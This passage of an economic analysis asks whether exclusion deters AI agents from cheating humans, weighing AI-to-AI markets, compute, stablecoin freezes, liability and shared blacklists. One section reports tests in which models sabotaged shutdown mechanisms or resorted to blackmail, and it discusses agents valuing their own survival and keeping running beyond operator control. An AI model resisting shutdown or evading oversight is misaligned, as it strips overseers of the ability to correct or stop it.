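This is close to the honesty condition. C is what a person saves by cheating, and the right-hand side is what they lose by giving up the relationship for the market.

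M rises with the number of people in the market, because buyers and sellers find one another more easily. As M rises, partners become unwilling to do the more demanding favours for each other, which makes the relationship worth less. If people want many different goods, a large enough market can end the favours. People who are patient enough will keep doing favours if the market is small enough.

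Kranton then lets newcomers choose whichever kind of trade left traders better off in the previous period. If the market starts out large enough, everyone ends up in it, sometimes even when they would all have been better off exchanging favours.

A similar feedback could operate among AI agents. Each agent that joined an AI-to-AI market would make it easier for the others to find partners. This would raise u for all of them, including any that had cheated people, so the threat of exclusion could weaken even if every new participant were honest.

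Kranton's historical example is the !Kung of the Kalahari, who shared meat and exchanged gifts such as knives and spears. According to John Yellen, they began to hoard goods after the government of Botswana encouraged trade with them. They stopped building their huts to face the centre of the village and moved their hearths indoors, where neighbours could not see what they had. Kranton's two explanations are that the market reduced what people lost by breaking with a gift partner and that it sold things no gift partner could provide. Because both changes came at once, the example can't show how much the weaker punishment mattered.

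Only the injured partner punishes a cheat in this model. Kranton points out that a network whose members shared news of cheating could punish more severely, so the model probably overstates how easily a market would undermine a whole group. She also assumes that people cannot combine the two kinds of trade. Someone who sells in the market has to wait for buyers, which leaves less time for favours. Partners therefore treat going to market as a breach. An AI agent might be able to sell in the market and keep up its favours at the same time.

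### Serving both markets at once

An income of 8 from AI traders would weaken exclusion as a punishment if an agent started earning it only after people dropped it, but an honest agent might have been earning it all along. Ignoring c for now, suppose the agent can serve people and AI traders at the same time. It earns 18 per period while honest and 8 after exclusion, so exclusion costs it 10 per period, the same as if there were no AI market, and the future loss is still 90. If exclusion also raises its input costs by 1, it loses 11 per period.

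In this case, the AI market does not weaken the threat of exclusion, however much it pays, because the agent would have that income whether or not humans excluded it.

A trader can combine two kinds of exchange. *Market and Non Market Exchange and Market Supporting* (2025) models people who take part both in a market, where the law enforces contracts, and in community exchange, where cheaters are permanently ostracized. Combining the two should be easier for AI agents than for people, since a deployer whose agent has too many customers can run a second copy.

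However, each copy needs computing capacity. If capacity is scarce, each hour an agent works for AI customers leaves it one hour less to work for people. Let s be the share of its potential AI income that an honest agent can earn alongside its human work. Exclusion then costs the agent v + su − w per period. The table uses the earlier values, v = 10, u = 8, b = 0 and c = 1.

| Share s of AI income earned alongside human work | Income while honest | Income after exclusion | Future loss at δ = 0.9 |
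|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 7 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 7 | 63 |
| 1 | 18 | 7 | 99 |

With g = 50, exclusion deters the agent again once s reaches about 0.32, meaning the agent can do about a third of its potential AI business while still working for humans. The claim that AI markets undermine exclusion therefore holds only if AI work mostly replaces human work.

Whether work for AI customers replaces work for human customers depends on the price of computing capacity. A deployer will serve both if it can rent more processors for less than the extra work brings in. If suppliers have no processors to spare, or charge so much that an extra job barely pays, the deployer has to choose, and it would choose the AI customers if they paid more. An agent about to leave the human market for that reason could cheat its last human customer without losing anything.

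AI trade could also replace human trade across the whole economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI labour replaces human labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers. People would have less to spend on agents' services, and v would fall. If input costs did not change, even an agent that served both markets would face a future loss of less than 50 once v dropped below 5.56.

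This threatens deterrence only if the gain from cheating does not fall along with people's spending. Poorer customers would presumably entrust less to an agent, so g might fall too. If both halved, the agent would have 25 to gain and 45 to lose, and exclusion would deter it as effectively as before.

### Income that keeps an agent running

One reply holds even for an agent that can serve both markets. Losing all human business may once have shut the agent down, but with AI customers it could cover its costs and keep running.

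Suppose staying in operation is worth 15 per period to the agent, on top of its income. Without an AI market, exclusion takes away its income of 10 and ends its operation, so it loses 25 per period. At δ = 0.9, the future loss is 225. With an AI market, the agent loses its human customers and the income of 10 but keeps running, so the future loss falls to 90. An agent that could gain 150 by cheating would therefore stay honest without the AI market but cheat with it.

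The AI market changes the outcome only for frauds that gain between 90 and 225. With or without the market, exclusion deters frauds with smaller gains, including the gain of 50 in the running example, and fails to deter those with larger gains. The market also strengthens deterrence in one way, because an honest agent with two sources of income is less likely to shut down for lack of money. This makes its future income more certain, which raises δ. At δ = 0.95, a loss of 10 per period is worth 190, enough to deter a fraud worth 150.

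The value of 15 is the hardest number in the argument to defend. For a deployer it is probably close to zero, because a firm runs an agent for the money the agent earns and can replace it. Xu writes that machines have no drive of their own to survive and that their goals have to come from outside. But Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and in which Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

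An agent with almost any long-running goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot pursue the goal once it stops. The tests are evidence that models sometimes act on that reason. They do not measure how much an agent would give up to keep running, which is what the 15 represents.

Even an agent that valued its own operation highly would need to turn its earnings into computing capacity. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers systems that could do this and so keep running after their operators lost interest or disappeared. It calls such systems a near-term possibility but acknowledges that agents typically still depend on a human operator for computing and tools.

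*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining AI and cryptocurrency, argues that a wallet lets an agent pay without anyone's approval but does not make the agent harder to shut down. AI customers could keep an agent from running out of money, but whoever administers its servers could still switch them off.

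## The view that excluded agents would still need what humans control

An AI agent could have many AI customers and still do poorly financially, because it has to pay for the computers it runs on and needs some way to receive money. People own or administer nearly all of these inputs. On the second view, exclusion would therefore hurt an agent through its costs, c, even if no AI trader refused to deal with it.

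In the running example, with u = 8 and b = 0, exclusion deters the agent again once the extra cost c reaches 3.56. The price increase needed to produce that cost depends on how much the agent normally spends on the input.

| Normal spending on the input per period | Price needed after exclusion, as a multiple of the normal price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 1.44 |

The table assumes the agent keeps buying the same amount. If it can economise, the price has to rise further. If it can't get an essential input at any price, it stops trading and w falls to zero.

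An excluded agent's extra cost depends on the cheapest supplier still willing to sell to it. If ten firms charge about the same for computing and nine refuse the agent, the extra cost stays close to zero as long as the tenth has capacity to spare. Refusals therefore raise the agent's costs substantially only if almost all suppliers refuse or the remaining ones are expensive.

Exclusion would then depend on suppliers refusing agents that have done them no harm, which is a lot to ask. In Greif's model, merchants turn away a known cheat because they would have to pay him more to keep him honest. A firm that rents out processors and takes payment in advance has no such reason, since the customer has little opportunity to cheat it. It would probably refuse an excluded agent only if the law required it to, if it feared liability for what the agent does, or if its other customers objected.

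### Computing capacity, electricity and chips

Most agents run on rented computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest sellers of cloud computing, and many smaller firms compete with them. Any of them can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms of service. But a single agent needs so little capacity that one willing host could keep it running, so in practice only governments could get every host to refuse it.

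Governments already take hosting away from people they accuse of serious crimes. IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026) describes the seizure of a cloud account that hosted backend systems for subsidiaries of a Cambodian conglomerate. US authorities allege that these subsidiaries helped criminals move the proceeds of investment frauds and scams. Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack* reports that later that year the Justice Department also seized cloud infrastructure supporting a North Korean hacking operation that had stolen more than $400 million in 18 months. An agent that had kept one customer's deposit would be unlikely to attract this much government attention.

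Withholding electricity would be a clumsy way to punish an agent. The data centre buys the power, and the utility can't tell one customer's program from another's, so it could stop the agent only by cutting off everyone in the building.

Chips come from far fewer firms. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Either could restrict supply almost alone. However, these firms do not sell to individual agents, and chips already in data centres keep working for years. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an extra cost that starts ten periods late counts for only about a third as much as one that starts at once.

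### Access to models

An agent also needs an AI model to run on, usually a large general-purpose one called a foundation model. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish firms that build their own foundation models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from firms that adapt someone else's. Training a foundation model has a high fixed cost, and whoever controls the models and the terms of access influences which other firms can supply agents.

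OpenAI used this kind of control in August 2026, after SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor, a coding tool that gives its users a choice of models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that OpenAI said X, another Musk company, had breached a contract with it.

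OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor resembles the shunning of a cheat, but the supposed victim, OpenAI, was the one refusing to trade, and Cursor had other suppliers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* cites Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, who put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at around 5 percent. Cursor had its own models and also offered Anthropic's Claude. Its users could still use OpenAI's models for some tasks by paying OpenAI directly.

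The contract also delayed the refusal. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the agreement provided for. According to Shah and Kalia, OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel after the change of ownership. An agent or deployer with a similar contract would have time to find another supplier before its costs rose.

An agent would lose all access to good models only if every developer of such models, and every firm that resells access, refused to serve it. There are few such developers, so an agreement among them is easier to imagine than one among all the hosts. But they compete for customers, and each would gain business if the others refused.

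### Payment services and frozen funds

The best evidence that a few companies can shut someone out comes from payments. Banks can close accounts, so an agent might prefer stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. But these issuers often have more direct control than a bank. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), they frequently keep the power to block an address, and the terms of Circle, which issues USDC, explicitly reserve that power. The holder of a blocked address still has the tokens but cannot move them.

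Two companies dominate the stablecoin business. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) put the value of Tether's USDT at $185 billion and that of USDC at $78 billion. If both refused an agent, the agent would lose access to most of the stablecoin economy.

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the response gives some idea of what issuers can do. The FBI blames North Korea, which has denied responsibility for such thefts. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* reports Tether's claim that it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes. Four issuers together froze about $2.67 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. By the time of Mint's report, the Justice Department had obtained court authority over $1.2 billion of the money the companies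 had already frozen.

But the hackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that can freeze them. In one partial exception, the council that oversees Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze 8,426 ether, IBTimes UK reports.

Freezing the proceeds of a fraud reduces g, the gain from cheating, and also makes it harder to earn money afterwards. The issuers froze about 42 percent of what the Binance hackers took. Freezing the same share in the running example would cut the agent's gain from 50 to 29. With u = 8 and c = 1, its future loss is 27, so cheating would still leave it better off by 2. Freezing 46 percent would be enough to deter it.

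The risk of a later freeze is also a cost. Suppose an excluded agent always keeps a balance of 20, and the issuer has an 18 percent chance in each period of finding and freezing it. The agent loses about 3.6 per period on average, which is enough to restore deterrence even if its other costs don't rise. *StableAML* (2026), which studies how to detect money laundering in stablecoins, reports that freezes have substantially raised the cost of illicit transactions, but it doesn't measure the increase in a way that would give a value for c.

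Freezes also tend to last. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether has unblocked 3.6 percent of the addresses it has ever blacklisted. A freeze is therefore a severe punishment, whether the holder cheated or was blocked by mistake.

It is less clear whether issuers would do any of this to a trader who had only broken a contract. Tether (2026) describes freezes in cases of sanctions evasion, crime and other unlawful conduct, often at the request of the more than 340 law enforcement agencies it works with. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* gives the example of a freeze of $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company. These cases show that issuers can withhold payment from almost anyone who uses their coins, but they are weak evidence that issuers would do so to enforce a blacklist of unreliable traders, which might contain thousands of disputed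 cases.

Customers could push issuers in that direction. After a theft from Drift, a smaller cryptocurrency exchange, one user told Fortune that people should swap Circle's coin, USDC, for Tether's, USDT, to punish Circle and reward Tether for how each had behaved. Drift chose USDT over USDC for its reopening. Most other holders did not follow. The supply of the two coins on Solana, the blockchain Drift uses, barely changed in the day after Tether's announcement.

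### Ownership and access to courts

States decide who can own property and who can use the courts. Hadfield and Koh point out that in ancient Athens only citizens could legally own land or go to court to enforce a contract. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and people would be less willing to contract with them if they were not registered.

AI agents lack this legal standing whether or not they have cheated, so exclusion cannot take it away. The deployer can own property and sue, and keeps those rights even if customers avoid its agent. Legal standing therefore adds nothing to c at present. If the law later allowed agents to own property, a state could withdraw that right from an agent that had cheated, and the agent could not get it from anyone else within that state's borders.

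How much an agent would need the courts depends on what it trades. A program can hold a payment until a piece of code passes a test, as in Xu's scheme, but it cannot easily settle a dispute over the quality of a report. An agent that wanted to buy a building or a power station would also need a state to recognise it as the owner.

### What the deployer has to lose

Exclusion could work even if the agent itself has little need for human trade, because today its earnings belong to the deployer, which may depend on that trade in other ways. The deployer may sell other products or need a bank loan, and its owners have to live among the people it has cheated.

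In the running example with c = 1, exclusion costs the deployer 27 in future income, 23 less than the 50 it can gain by cheating. Cheating would no longer pay if customers also stopped buying the deployer's other products and it lost at least 2.56 per period as a result. A fine of 23 would have the same effect if it were certain to be imposed. So would a lawsuit for the return of the 50, if the victim had at least a 46 percent chance of winning and collecting. Having AI customers does not protect the deployer from the fine or the lawsuit.

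The lawsuit works only if the law holds the deployer responsible. Hadfield and Koh explain that, under the usual rules of agency, a person who hires an agent is liable for what the agent does within the authority they gave it or appeared to give it. An AI agent's authority is unclear if its only instruction is to make money. The deployer could argue that it never authorised fraud, while the victim could reply that the deployer sent the agent out to make deals and let it choose the methods.

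Rules that don't require fault would not close the gap completely. Hadfield and Koh note that even strict product liability has exceptions, such as when a consumer uses the product in a way nobody could have foreseen. If these doubts cut the victim's chance of recovering the money to one in four, the deployer's expected loss would be 39.5, and cheating would be profitable again.

A deployer that can keep the proceeds by pleading ignorance also has a reason to give vague instructions and supervise loosely. The obvious remedy is strict liability, which would make the deployer pay for whatever its agent does. But Hadfield and Koh say it is unclear whether users will have the technical means to control their agents reliably. A deployer that can't control its agent can respond to strict liability only by choosing another agent or using none. Strict liability might then prevent some honest trade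 along with some frauds.

### Assets that a court can seize

A judgment is worth no more than the assets available to pay it. If a deployer has only 10 for a court to take, even a lawsuit that is certain to succeed raises the expected loss only from 27 to 37. In this example, the deployer needs at least 23 within the court's reach before the threat of a lawsuit deters it.

The same figure would apply to an agent with legal personhood and assets of its own. Seizing those assets has an advantage over exclusion, because the agent loses them however much it could earn elsewhere. Seizure still works only if the agent cares about losing them.

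Seizing money from a program's wallet is not always technically difficult. The Department of Justice (2026) thanked Tether for helping to transfer cryptocurrency worth $61 million that investigators had traced to fraud. Tether did not need the wallet holders' cooperation. To seize bitcoin, however, a court would usually need the private key or the help of a company that held the coins for the agent.

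Seizable assets might also make an agent more attractive to trade with, because customers can entrust more to an agent when they know there is something to recover. An excluded agent that had lost its assets, or had put them out of reach, would not have this advantage with AI traders either, so u might be lower than for an agent in good standing.

### Whether other suppliers would step in

Open-weight models are the most obvious weakness in the argument that agents depend on human suppliers. As Hadfield and Koh describe them, anyone can download these models to their own computer and modify them, so the developer cannot later refuse access. They add that smaller open-weight models lack the capabilities of the largest ones. For an agent that had to switch to an open-weight model, the penalty would mostly be lower earnings. If customers paid 3.56 less per period for its work, this would restore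 deterrence as effectively as an equal rise in costs. For routine work the loss might be much smaller, and an agent that already used an open-weight model would lose nothing.

The agent would still need a computer, but it could look for one abroad. According to The Paypers, Tether now works with law enforcement agencies in 73 countries, which leaves many others. Even one country with enough computing capacity and no interest in enforcing foreign blacklists would limit c to whatever premium its hosts could charge. Those hosts may depend on foreign chips or on payments in dollars, which would expose them to foreign pressure, and the Huione group's cloud account was within American reach even though the group was based in Cambodia. But governments have to spend money and risk goodwill to apply such pressure, so they are unlikely to apply much of it over an ordinary breach of contract.

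Resellers also limit how much a supplier's refusal can cost the agent. A firm that buys capacity in bulk and rents it out in small amounts may know little about its customers. Suppose the agent normally spends 4 per period on computing, and a reseller charges 50 percent more. Then c is only 2, the future loss is 36, and the agent cheats. A supplier that wanted to exclude the agent would have to make its resellers enforce the same blacklist, and they would lose sales.

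Deployers who conceal their identities are a problem for the other half of the argument. Shahidi and colleagues list hiding one's identity in a transaction among the reasons people might use an agent. A victim can't sue a deployer nobody can find, and customers can't boycott its other products. People could protect themselves by entrusting very little to an agent without a named owner, which would keep g small, but they would also turn away honest deployers with good reasons for privacy.

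## The view that AI traders would themselves shun agents that cheat humans

On the third view, many AI customers would refuse to deal with an agent that people have excluded, because they would learn of its fraud from the human blacklist. These refusals would raise b, the share of its AI income that the agent loses, and so lower its outside option, w = (1 − b)u − c. With u = 8 and c = 1, w falls to the ceiling of 4.44 once b reaches 0.32, and from that point exclusion by humans deters the agent again.

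### Why AI traders might honour a human blacklist

AI traders would try to avoid being cheated themselves. An agent that kept one customer's deposit may keep the next one's, and probably will if it still runs on the same model with the same instructions. A trader choosing between two suppliers of equal quality and price loses nothing by picking the one with the clean record.

Checking that record would take almost no effort if people and AI traders shared a blacklist. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes what can happen when groups don't share records. A woman joined an online support group and pretended to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy. The members found her out and drove her away. She moved on to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her, and then joined another.

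AI traders that also sell to people have a further reason to refuse to deal with an excluded agent, because their human customers may object. Suppose such a trader earns 10 per period from people and could gain 1 per period by hiring the excluded agent. If it would have no other income after losing its human customers, it stands to lose 90, so it should refuse if the risk of losing them exceeds about 1.1 percent per period. If it could earn 7 per period from AI traders instead, it stands to lose only 27 and can accept a risk of up to about 3.7 percent. Trade among AI agents therefore weakens the threat against both the cheat and those who deal with it, by replacing some of the income they would lose from people.

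### How many traders would have to refuse

A value of b = 0.32 means that about a third of AI traders must refuse only if the agent's income falls in proportion to the number of partners it loses. An agent that can do only one job at a time doesn't need most of the market, so its income may fall by less.

Suppose the agent can approach k traders in each period and needs only one to hire it. If a share f of all traders refuse to deal with it, all k turn it down with probability fᵏ, so on average it loses a share fᵏ of its AI income. Exclusion deters cheating again once fᵏ reaches 0.32.

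| Traders the agent can approach per period | Share of traders that must refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 99% |

Software can send out a hundred offers in seconds, so the bottom of the table is probably the more realistic part.

Refusals could still hurt the agent by lowering the price it gets. A trader who knows that most others have turned the agent away can offer it less. If every willing trader paid 32 percent less, exclusion would deter the agent even though it always found work. A trader could insist on a discount like that if it were the only one willing to deal with the agent, but several willing traders would bid against one another until the discount covered only the extra risk of dealing with a known cheat.

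That extra risk may be modest. In an invented example, 5 percent of agents with clean records cheat an AI customer in a given period, 15 percent of blacklisted agents do, and the customer loses 10 each time. A blacklisted agent is then worth 1 less per period to the customer, which is an eighth of u. For this risk alone to raise b to 0.32, blacklisted agents would have to be about 26 percentage points more likely to cheat than the others.

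However, near-unanimous refusal to trade with an agent that cheats humans is easier to imagine among AI traders than among people. If most AI traders ran on a few models, or bought through marketplaces that hid blacklisted sellers by default, a few developers and marketplace operators could shut the agent out of most of the market.

### What a newcomer earns

Even if no AI trader checked the human blacklist, an excluded agent might earn little at first because nobody in the AI market would know it. Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, model a community whose members know nothing about one another's pasts. They meet at random and then decide whether to stay together, but some are too impatient to be worth trusting. Partners begin with a testing phase and cooperate fully only if it goes well.

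*The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023), a later restatement, explains why the slow start matters. A cheat can leave and immediately find a new partner who doesn't know what happened, so cheating can be deterred only if a new relationship is worth less than an established one.

The outside option in the honesty condition is now a fresh start. In the running example, the condition holds only if a fresh start is worth no more than a steady 4.44 per period.

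A custom of starting small is hard to maintain, because any two partners would rather skip the testing phase. They can trust each other immediately as long as everyone else is still cautious, since whichever of them cheated would have to start slowly with someone new. If every pair skipped the testing phase, a cheat could start again without a penalty, and cooperation would collapse. Ghosh and Ray's solution relies on the presence of habitual cheats. When there are enough of them, each pair has its own reason to begin with a small order or loan.

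This could partly offset the weakening of deterrence by an AI-to-AI market. If many excluded agents moved to that market, AI traders would have more reason to test strangers, and each new arrival would earn less. People might also benefit. Ghosh and Ray point out that a sector with legally enforced contracts gives people in informal business better alternatives, but may also draw away the untrustworthy ones. An AI market that attracted cheats might likewise leave people dealing with a more honest set of agents.

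Friedman and Resnick reach a similar conclusion about newcomers. In their model, everyone can see the past conduct of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Players meet at random in pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. If names were permanent, players could sustain full cooperation by punishing whoever had cheated in the previous period. With free names, a cheat can avoid that punishment by coming back as a newcomer.

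The remedy is to treat newcomers badly. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it to become established themselves. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". People who traded cards for the game Magic online had a milder version, in which the person without a reputation sent their card first. Honest newcomers are treated this way because other people can change their names. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced in each period, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes.

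An agent that had cheated a person would have to pay these dues too, but they might not be high enough to deter it. The dues are meant to stop agents from cheating AI traders and returning under a new name, so their size depends on how much an agent could take from an AI trader. If that amount is 10, dues worth 10 at the moment of cheating are enough. An agent that cheats a person would then face a future loss of 37 instead of 27, which is still less than the 50 it gains.

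To deter the agent from cheating, the dues would have to be worth 23, roughly what it would lose by earning nothing in its first four or five periods among AI traders. Traders who withheld payment until the work had passed a check would risk little by dealing with strangers, so they would have little reason to demand such high dues. An agent planning a fraud could also join the AI market and pay its dues beforehand, and the dues would then no longer deter it.

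Permanent names would make dues unnecessary because a cheat could not escape its record. But if AI traders ignored the part of that record covering its dealings with humans, they would accept the cheat on the same terms as any honest newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick propose a permanent name that keeps its owner's identity private. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies one name per person for each "arena", such as a set of related support groups, without learning which name it has certified. Others distrust anyone without a certified name. A cheat would have to use the same name in the human and AI markets if they counted as one arena, but could otherwise get a second, clean name. The intermediary would also need to decide what counts as one participant. A deployer can start any number of copies of an agent, so the certificate would probably have to belong to the deployer.

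### Why AI traders might disregard the accusation

An agent's record of cheating people is useful to an AI trader only if it helps predict how that agent will treat AI traders. Honesty towards people and honesty towards AIs may be separate traits. A fraud that works by wearing down a tired customer may fail against a program that checks every delivery. A deployer could also instruct its agent to exploit people but deal fairly with other agents.

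Exclusion by humans might make the agent more reliable in the AI market. If it had no human customers left and earned 7 per period from AI traders, it could gain 50 by cheating one of them, but it would lose 63 in future income if the AI traders then excluded it too.

AI traders may also doubt human accusers, since they might be unable to question them or to tell a broken promise from a misunderstanding. Greif's argument about two coalitions implies that each AI trader has another reason to ignore human complaints if it expects the others to ignore them. By the same reasoning, AI traders that expected one another to honour the human blacklist might continue to honour it.

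### What language-model agents do with a partner's record

In experiments, AI agents show some willingness to act on a partner's past behavior, though how much depends on how they learn about it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting six language models to cooperate. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without.

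Each agent was told to maximise its own points in four games where a player gains by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 2 points each and two cheats got 1 each, while a cheat who met a cooperator got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The other games involved contributing to a shared fund, undercutting a rival's price and sharing the returns on an investment. In the table, 0 is the score agents would get if everyone cheated, and 1 is the score they would get if everyone cooperated.

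| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game with no further arrangement | 0.072 |
| New partners each round, with their records and those of their past partners | 0.227 |
| New partners each round, with their own records only | 0.321 |
| The same partners every round | 0.587 |
| A mediator that plays for everyone who delegates to it | 0.695 |
| Contracts that transfer points according to what players do | 0.801 |

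Reputation helped, but much less than the other arrangements. Agents did punish cheats, cheating 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had cheated in the previous round. But they were bad at rewarding honesty, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Newcomers in these games did not have to earn trust, so a cheat that could take a new name would have been treated better than an agent with a good record.

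Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts are easier for the models to use because they spell out the incentives, whereas the agents had to interpret a history and had no agreed way to do so. He cautions that other versions of the same arrangements might rank differently. If the ranking holds in real markets, it counts against the third view, because AI traders that can protect themselves with contracts have less need to ask about a partner's past.

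Reputation worked much better in an experiment that let agents talk about one another. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play a game in which one agent could give up a small amount to give another a larger benefit. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never return the favour. Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave, and the other two gave 8 and 36 percent of the time. When each recipient could tell the whole group what the donor had done, in one of five tones, the models' rates of giving rose to between 60 and 100 percent, with five models at 94 percent or higher.

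When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave, the others gave it less and less as reports accumulated. Two agents that praised each other and slandered everyone else mostly did worse than the agents they slandered, because the more capable models compared the reports with their own experience. This protects against slander, but it might also protect an agent that had cheated only people. AI traders that the agent had always paid on time could mistake a true human complaint for a false one.

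The form of a blacklist may matter too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when they had been told, several models did worse than with gossip. A blacklist entry that explained what an agent had done might therefore affect its income more than an entry that gave only its name.

Neither experiment required agents to give up a profitable deal. In the giving game, an agent that refuses to help a cheat keeps what it would have given up by helping. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating earns an agent more in that round whatever the partner has done. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether AI traders would turn down money to exclude a cheat. The agents in these experiments also could not choose their partners. *Diagon*, the test market for hired work, let agents return to partners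 they liked, and *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) examined which partners agents choose when the candidates have different personalities, but neither gave the candidates a history of cheating people.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) gives only limited support to the suspicion that AI agents would side with their own kind. Chen put agents built on fifteen OpenAI and three Claude models into small societies, typically of eight members split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. After ten rounds of sharing out points, each agent divided ten more between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep some for itself. The group name alone typically made a difference of about 2 points. On eleven of the OpenAI models, watching the groups favour their own members added roughly another 3.5 to 8 points.

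In all fifteen OpenAI models, favouritism almost disappeared when Chen scripted a history in which the group had treated everyone equally, and it reversed when the scripted group had favoured outsiders. Eleven of the models also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest preferred the stingy member. Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly after the ten live rounds, although Astra did favour one side when Chen showed it a scripted history of favouritism.

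If these results carry over to trade, AI agents would largely copy how they had seen other AI agents treat a human blacklist, so the market's early habits could last. But agents may react differently to a group called "AI" than to one called "Blue". Tewolde reports that models generally cooperate more with a partner when told that it makes similar decisions, and that a random similarity score works about as well as a meaningful one. An excluded agent might benefit from such misplaced trust.

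### An experiment with a human blacklist

None of these experiments tested how agents respond to a blacklist made by people. Such a test would need a market in which AI buyers are free to hire or refuse any seller. Some sellers would have a record of keeping a customer's deposit. The experimenters would independently vary whether the victim was a person or an AI agent and whether the report came from a register kept by people or by AI traders.

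If buyers ignored frauds against people no matter which register reported them, they would be treating honesty towards people as a separate trait from honesty towards AI agents. They would be discounting reports from outsiders if they ignored the human register even when the victim was an AI agent.

The accused sellers would also have to charge less than their rivals, so that buyers who refused them would pay more. Some buyers should have human customers who can see which suppliers they use, and others should sell only to AI agents. Comparing the two groups would show how much of any refusal came from the risk of losing human customers. Including sellers with no record would show whether a cheat could do better by changing its name.

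Such an experiment could measure b directly. If accused sellers earned 70 percent as much as otherwise identical sellers with clean records, b would be 0.3, just too low to deter the agent in the running example. The sellers would need to be free to approach as many buyers as they liked, because limiting each to one buyer per round would make refusals look more damaging than they would be in an open market.

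## The view that the outcome depends on rules at the border between the two economies

According to the fourth view, an excluded agent's prospects depend partly on rules that people could write. Those rules would affect what it could earn from AI traders (u), how much of that it would lose to refusals (b) and how much more it would pay for inputs (c).

Tomašev and colleagues provide the vocabulary for this view, though they were worried about financial crises spreading from agents to people, not about fraud. They classify agent economies by origin and by the permeability of the border with the human economy. Somebody can build an agent economy deliberately, for instance to run safe experiments, or it can arise spontaneously as people adopt agents.

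Permeability, in the broad sense used here, is the extent to which events in one economy can influence the other. It covers flows of both money and information, which have opposite effects on exclusion. If money crosses easily, an excluded agent can spend its earnings from AI trade in the human economy, which raises its outside option, w. If records cross easily, AI traders can learn that the agent cheated someone, which raises b and lowers w.

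### What a border does to an excluded agent's income

Suppose a deployer wants dollars, and AI traders pay its agent in a currency that nobody will exchange. However much the agent earns, w is zero. In a fully open economy, the deployer can spend all of it. Let q be the share of AI income that survives the crossing, so that

w = q(1 − b)u − c.

With u = 8, b = 0 and c = 1, exclusion again deters cheating once q falls to 0.68. A partly open border is therefore enough, as long as an excluded agent loses about a third of its AI income.

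An agent that cared only about staying in operation might accept a currency that could buy only computing. But data centre owners pay their bills in ordinary money, so they would accept such a currency only if they could exchange it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might oversee the exchange between agent currencies and ordinary ones. An overseer could then turn away an excluded agent.

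The outcome depends heavily on whether the border rules treat all agents alike. The table uses the running example (v = 10, δ = 0.9), in which the agent gains 50 by cheating.

| Rule at the border | Future loss if AI work replaces human work | Future loss if the agent can do both |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 27 | 99 |
| Every agent loses 32% of its AI income | 50 | 99 |
| Only excluded agents are stopped | 90 | 162 |

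A border charge on every agent adds no deterrence for an agent that can serve both markets, because the agent pays it both before and after exclusion. The charge only costs the honest agent 2.56 per period. A border that stops only excluded agents deters cheating much more, because a cheat also loses its AI income. An agent that serves both markets then has more to lose than it would if there were no AI market.

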